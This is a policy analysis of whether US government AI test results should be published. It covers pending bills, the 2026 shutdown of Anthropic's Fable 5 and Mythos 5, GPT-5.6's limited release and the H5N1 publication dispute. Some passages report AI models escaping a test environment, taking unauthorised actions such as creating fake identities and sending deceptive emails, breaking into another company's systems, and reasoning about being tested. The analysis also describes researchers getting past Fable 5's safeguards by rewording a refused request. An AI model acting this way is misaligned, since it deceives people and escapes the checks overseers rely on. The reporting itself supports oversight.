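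Each developer would receive a formal report on its system. Within 360 days, Congress would get a plan for permanent oversight that includes a summary of the test results, and it would get an update every year. The bill does not require the department to publish any of this or to write it in unclassified form. It mentions independent assessments "to maintain transparency and reliability", but those would also be classified. Congress would still gain from the bill, because the June 2026 order gives it no right to such a summary.

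The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would leave publication mainly to developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues. A developer would have to publish the results of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does. The developer could redact the results to protect trade secrets, its defences against misuse, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It would have to explain each redaction publicly and send the full text to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

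The developer could postpone the public report if it released a model only under confidentiality terms imposed for security reasons and gave the Under Secretary the report on time. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview might have qualified, depending on what its partners had signed. If so, the public would not have seen the results until a wider release.

The bill would also require each of the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator would review the developer's handling of catastrophic risk, including the risk from models used only inside the company. It would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

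An official who thought a redaction in such a copy went too far could ask the Under Secretary to review it. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide and could read the full report privately. Only the Under Secretary, the Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could start a review, which excludes the public and the evaluator. A developer that breached its publication duties could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

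Officials could use this review to complain that a developer had hidden too much, but the bill's sections on transparency and assessment give them no procedure for complaining that it had published too much. That protects a company that wants to release its own alarming result over the administration's objections. But the company could also agree to an informal request from officials to redact the result. The Under Secretary, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), would then judge the redaction, so a determined White House could influence the review through the Secretary.

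The same sections do not require CAISI or the NSA to publish their own tests. They also exempt from FOIA the evaluators' reports that the Under Secretary holds, so a requester could not use FOIA to get the unredacted copy. Incident reports would be confidential as well. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, said that a model's recent escape from its developer's test environment "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But under the bill, the developer would report such an escape privately to Commerce, and Congress would receive only anonymised, combined information, starting in January 2028.

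Three newer proposals would give the government a larger role in testing. Transformer reported in December that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

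Transformer's account covers who would test models and who could stop them, but not who could publish the results. Under the MONITOR Act, the public might learn of a refusal to approve a model when it was not released, even if the score behind the refusal stayed secret. Government evaluators inside companies could see models that the private assessors at OpenAI may not write about. But as federal employees they would be subject to the Trade Secrets Act, so without an explicit power to publish, they might inform officials but not the public.

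Anthropic has circulated a draft AI safety bill to members of Congress. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would test their models and publish reports on new ones. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly and report certain imminent dangers to the department within 72 hours. Only Commerce could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so.

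Anthropic has an obvious interest in that last rule, since the government forced its best models offline in June. The rule could still benefit the public, because Commerce would have to put its evidence in writing to persuade a judge. Some of that evidence might reach the public record, though a court could seal the sensitive parts.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who must publish | Secrecy exceptions | Who decides a dispute over secrecy |
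|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Nobody; reports go to developers and Congress | All the testing is classified | No process |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developers, plus licensed evaluators for the largest | Developers | Trade secrets, safety defences, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, privacy | Under Secretary of Commerce, for evaluators' reports |
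| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations under a new Commerce regulator | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations under a Commerce regulator that approves releases | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts describes it | Developers and registered evaluators | Developers | Not reported | Not reported; a judge decides whether to halt a model |

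Neither of the two bills with full public texts would guarantee publication of a government finding when the President objects. For example, if the NSA found that a model could attack industrial controllers, neither the Hawley–Blumenthal bill nor the transparency and assessment rules of the July FRONTIER Act would require anyone to release that result. Under FRONTIER, the public might learn the same fact from the developer, if the developer's own tests had found it and the developer chose not to redact it.

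These bills have little time left in the current Congress. According to Saxena, in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on FRONTIER and thought the parts of his wider AI package could go to the House floor as one bill in December. If the bills lapse, their sponsors could reintroduce them with a requirement that government testers publish their findings.

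## What secrecy and publication do to security and oversight

The AI bills before Congress would leave most government test results unpublished. Whether that is a mistake depends on how publication affects attackers and defenders of computer systems, and on what legislators and customers need to know to judge the government's decisions. Much of the evidence comes from two disputes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline without publishing a technical reason, and in 2011 an advisory board asked two journals to cut the methods from papers on bird flu.

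### The case for secrecy

An attacker can act on a published test result the same day, while the people who run the affected systems may need months to protect them. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, including EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, attackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea used EternalBlue to spread the WannaCry ransomware to more than 200,000 computers, disrupting about a third of England's hospital trusts. Working exploit code is among the most dangerous things an AI evaluation can produce, and EternalBlue suggests it stays dangerous well after a patch exists. Secrecy also contributed to the damage, because the NSA had reportedly known of the flaw for more than five years before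 it told Microsoft.

Publication can also reveal which attacks the government can detect, though this harm is hard to measure. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, said in 2016 that Snowden's leaks had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by about seven years. This is one of the few figures officials have offered for the damage, but outsiders cannot check it, and the encryption also protected ordinary users.

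Tests lose their value once models can look up the answers. CAISI read transcripts of models attempting 40 hacking tasks from Cybench, a public benchmark, and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 got the solution online in three cases and OpenAI's o3 in one. It found no such cases for the other models it checked. The numbers are small, but a tester who looked only at scores would have counted all four as successes.

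Developers could also aim just below a published threshold. The newsletter mtslive suggests in *OpenAI Learns to Limbo* that OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-5.6 Sol after the government showed it would restrict models as capable as Mythos. There is no public evidence of such a plan, but developers do have an incentive to do this.

Finally, publication might discourage developers from volunteering their models, just as leaks might.

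### The case for publication

Publication lets people who did not write a report find the mistakes in it. It also lets other developers learn about dangers they share. In July 2026 AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The result is little evidence of how they treat ordinary customers, because AISI had given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, but any laboratory running similar tests needed to know about it.

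The same newsletter reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a test. Irregular, the contractor that had misconfigured the test, said the misconfiguration was the same type of mistake that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A developer that read Anthropic's account could check its own tests for the error.

Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. After the August briefing on the testing framework, smaller developers feared that customers would prefer models that look "government-approved". The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, and some of their developers do not know whether they could submit one. Protect Democracy says that a company excluded from early access to a model cannot find out why. People outside the briefing cannot tell whether these fears are exaggerated.

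Legislators and customers also need evidence to judge developers' and agencies' decisions. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that government testing achieves little if testers cannot verify that a model is safe to release and the company can ignore them. Publication would not solve either problem, but a company that ignored a public finding would have to explain itself to its customers.

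### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who defend software.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next three days. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. Axios does not name them, so readers cannot tell whether any competes with Anthropic.

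On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, they called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which they did not describe. Protect Democracy's complaint states that the 90-minute deadline came with the written directive, but by Axios' account the deadline had expired about three hours before the directive arrived.

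That directive was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Trump had approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

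Lutnick gave no technical reason. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. It also doubts that letting someone send questions to a model counts as exporting it, since the user never receives the model's files. The public could examine Lutnick's legal argument only because Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

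Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company obtained a report that it believed was Amazon's and asked Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has advised the government, to review it. According to Kahn's *'Fix this code'* (2026), she found that the researchers had reworded an ordinary defensive request that the model had refused. The model then repaired flawed code, which required it to find the flaws. She thought defenders needed this ability and that blocking it would only make the model less useful to them. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that other models could do similar work.

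Anthropic chose the reviewer, and many of the signatories had probably not read the report. The company later published a stronger argument in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to produce one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders could have repeated the comparison if they had had the report.

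The government may have had better reasons than it gave. An official told Axios that other models were not as dangerous as Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report, based on a single source, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern with it. If that was the real reason, the argument over Amazon's report was about the wrong issue, and the public had no way to know. Kahn also cites an unnamed source's claim that Anthropic had inflamed the dispute by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat". If this is true, asking an independent expert to check the evidence made the dispute worse.

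Congress had little more information than the public. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order and for any tests of whether rival models had the same ability (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). They asked for a reply by 26 June and offered a classified discussion.

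The main public explanation came at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

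But Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be accurate, since officials might still worry about a model with excellent safeguards. CAISI has not published its evaluation, which could show how it reached its view.

The government reversed its decision in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, in a letter quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). He lifted all the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

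By then the public knew the decision, most of its legal basis and one disputed finding, but almost all of this information came from Anthropic, Moussouris and leaks. The government had published no threshold, score or conclusion of its own.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reported that officials wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before hostile governments could use the model. Nobody published the criteria for choosing customers.

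On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). OpenAI objected to making such limited access the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders as well as attackers (OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026)). CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The company released the model to everyone on 9 July.

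The White House denied that it had approved anything, and an official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". Yet a week earlier Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). If officials do not admit to making a decision, nobody can ask for their criteria or appeal the decision.

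Readers had far more technical information about GPT-5.6 than about the reasons for limiting it. OpenAI reported that Sol, the strongest version, had found flaws in two web browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI placed the model below the "Critical" level of its own safety framework. METR (2026) published an evaluation the same day, saying it had seen the model reason about being tested and warning that a better-behaved successor might only have learned to avoid detection.

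These publications show that a developer and an evaluator can describe a powerful model's hacking ability and flaws without releasing attack code. They do not explain the restriction, because the model was not critically dangerous by OpenAI's measure. Officials may have disagreed with that measure or not trusted it.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between humans. In 2011 two teams funded by the US government altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use in place of humans in flu studies. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside advisers, to review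 both.

In December the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the journals to print the general conclusion but remove "methodological and other details that could enable replication" (National Institutes of Health, 2011). It thought the risk of misuse outweighed the benefits for vaccines and for monitoring the virus in birds. The board had no legal power over the journals (Epstein, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 2025). The editors would consider the cuts only if the government could give the full details to the scientists and health officials who needed them.

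In March 2012 the board reversed itself. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's methods, data and conclusions after further revision. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority explained that the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the research in the near term. One of the authors had clarified that the altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it into their noses or windpipes, not when they caught it through the air. New field data also suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials track dangerous strains. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone make a dangerous virus, and that the benefits for monitoring would come slowly if at all.

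The board also worried that if the United States held back information that could help other countries prepare for a pandemic, those countries might share less in return. In February, after a World Health Organization meeting, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 nations had called for full publication.

Redaction had also proved impractical. Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) that there was no good international system for passing on the missing details and that no agency was willing to run one. The board's first recommendation was a sensible compromise in principle, but it depended on such a system.

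After the reversal, Michael Osterholm, another board member, accused NIH of slanting the second meeting toward publication, which NIH denied (CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*). NIH had funded the research, so it was not a neutral host. The NIH director and the health secretary accepted the board's advice in April. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he could submit his revised paper. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

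Nobody has traced an outbreak or an attack to either paper. This is encouraging but weak evidence that publication was safe, because few people have both the skill and the wish to misuse such work. The benefits are also uncertain. In 2013 Cambodia had 26 human cases of H5N1, 14 of them fatal, and investigators found that many patients carried strains that partly matched the laboratory one. *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* reports that the quick response may have brought a vaccine at least a month closer. But the virus had not spread between people, and the article states that nobody can prove the response prevented a pandemic.

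The more lasting result was that in 2012 the government began to review such experiments before funding them, when it could still change the design or refuse the money. Those policies cover only research that the government funds. AI testing has no good equivalent, because by the time an evaluator finds a dangerous ability, the developer has already built the model.

### What past disclosures and excess secrecy have cost

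Officials have long admitted that they classify too much. At a House hearing in 2004, a senior Pentagon security official made an informed guess that about half of classification decisions were excessive, and the director of ISOO, the office that supervises classification, thought the share might be higher. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that year that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified.

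Too much secrecy can also be dangerous. In August 2001 the FBI arranged the arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda member who had aroused suspicion at a flight school. The 9/11 Commission concluded that publicity about his arrest and a possible hijacking might have derailed the attacks. This is speculative, but it suggests that a public warning can sometimes disrupt a plot.

Disclosures have often done less harm than officials predicted. After Chelsea Manning's leak to WikiLeaks, the Pentagon set up a large task force to assess the damage. Its leader, Brigadier General Robert Carr, testified in 2013 that he knew of nobody the enemy had killed for being named in the files. Deaths are a narrow measure of harm, though, and the leak may well have made foreign sources more reluctant to talk.

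Disclosure can also speed up fixes. Ashish Arora and colleagues estimated in 2010 that disclosing a software flaw made its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. AI developers have similar incentives, but no patch exists for some dangerous abilities.

### Costs and gains for each part of a finding

After the H5N1 dispute, the board drafted four tests for deciding whether a flu study needs redaction, delay or limited distribution (NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012)). The board would ask whether the potential harm is substantial, whether it could happen soon, whether countermeasures are lacking, and whether someone could misuse the work with little extra knowledge or equipment. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks adds a test at least as important for AI, which is how far the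 technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools. If Anthropic's comparison with other models was right, the case for hiding Amazon's technique was weak by that test.

The table applies these tests to the six parts of a finding.

| Part | What publishing it would cost | What publishing it would gain | How long the cost lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | Attackers get working exploits, or models learn the answers | Experts can check whether the test measures real danger | Until most users install a patch; decades for nuclear weapons data |
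| Threshold | Developers may aim just below it | Companies can plan, and outsiders can see whether officials treat rivals alike | Until testers replace it |
| Method | Details may show which attacks the government recognises; an outline costs little | Outsiders can find errors and repeat the test | Until the techniques become common knowledge |
| Score | Attackers learn which model to use or steal | Customers and legislators can compare models | Often months, until freely available models catch up |
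| Conclusion | Attackers may learn where to look | Operators can protect themselves | Until operators act; years if no fix exists |
| Decision | Usually little | The people affected can challenge it | Usually until the decision takes effect |

The estimate of how long scores should stay classified depends on how quickly other models catch up. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, matched a four-month-old American model in hacking ability, according to CAISI, so a ten-year classification would last far longer than needed.

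### Where a delay or a summary is enough

A delay satisfies both sides when the danger has a foreseeable end. If the NSA found that a model could exploit a flaw in an industrial controller, it could tell the manufacturer, wait until operators had installed the patch, and then publish its score and conclusion. The delay needs a fixed limit, since an agency could otherwise postpone publication indefinitely while waiting for the last operators to install the patch.

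A summary works for readers who need to act on a finding but not check it, such as the manager of a water plant. It works less well in a dispute about evidence. In June 2026, the main question was whether Fable 5 could do anything that other models could not. A statement that officials had found a serious risk would not have answered that question, but a table of results for several models might have, without revealing the prompts.

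Some conflicts are harder to resolve. Publishing the details of the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December could endanger data long before everyone could switch to safer methods. A developer needs the exact threshold for a "covered" model to know whether its model crosses it, but could also use that figure to aim just below it. The government could give the figure to any developer that submits a model and publish the general abilities that it measures, though a developer could still use what it learned to design its next model.

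Emergencies are the hardest cases. If Fable 5 had posed an immediate threat, publishing the technique on 12 June would have been reckless. Within three days, however, Moussouris had described it publicly, so keeping it secret after that protected very little. Even on the first day, Commerce could have said publicly what kind of ability worried it and what the conditions were for restoring access, without revealing how to bypass the safeguards.

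### What publication over an objection could do to testing and alliances

If a Senate committee published an NSA conclusion about a model over the President's objection, developers might refuse to lend their next models to the government.

The events of 2026 suggest that large American developers would probably keep cooperating. After the directive, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access, staff to work alongside its testers, computing power for its research and advance copies of the company's reports on misuse. Kessler said at the July hearing that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route. A company that has seen the government take a rival's best product off the market has more reason to fear the consequences of refusing to cooperate than an embarrassing sentence in a Senate report. It may still share less while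 cooperating, for instance by answering only the questions testers ask.

Publishing companies' confidential details would be riskier than publishing a conclusion. Some companies report software flaws to the government because a 2015 law shields them from liability. When the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, its clearinghouse for such flaws, a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" unless the law was renewed. Congress would damage companies' trust if it published what they had reported in confidence.

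Allied governments are more likely to react badly. In the nearest precedent, an ally published American intelligence. In February 2010 a British appeals court released a summary of American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee, over the British foreign secretary's objection. The court was partly reassured because an American judge had already published similar findings. The White House still warned that the ruling would complicate intelligence sharing, and in 2012 Kenneth Clarke, Britain's justice secretary, said he was sure the Americans had begun sharing less. In 2013 Parliament limited the courts' power to order such disclosures.

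If Congress published information that Britain's AISI had supplied in confidence, British officials could react the same way. They already have a grievance because AISI has lost early access to some American models. A committee could avoid much of the damage by removing British material before voting, which would be easy if the original report marked the source of each passage. It would be much harder with a joint evaluation, such as the one CAISI and AISI made of Kimi K3, because the two governments' findings may be impossible to separate. A committee that wanted to publish a secret joint finding would have to ask the British first, and British ministers might refuse for reasons unrelated to the President's objection.
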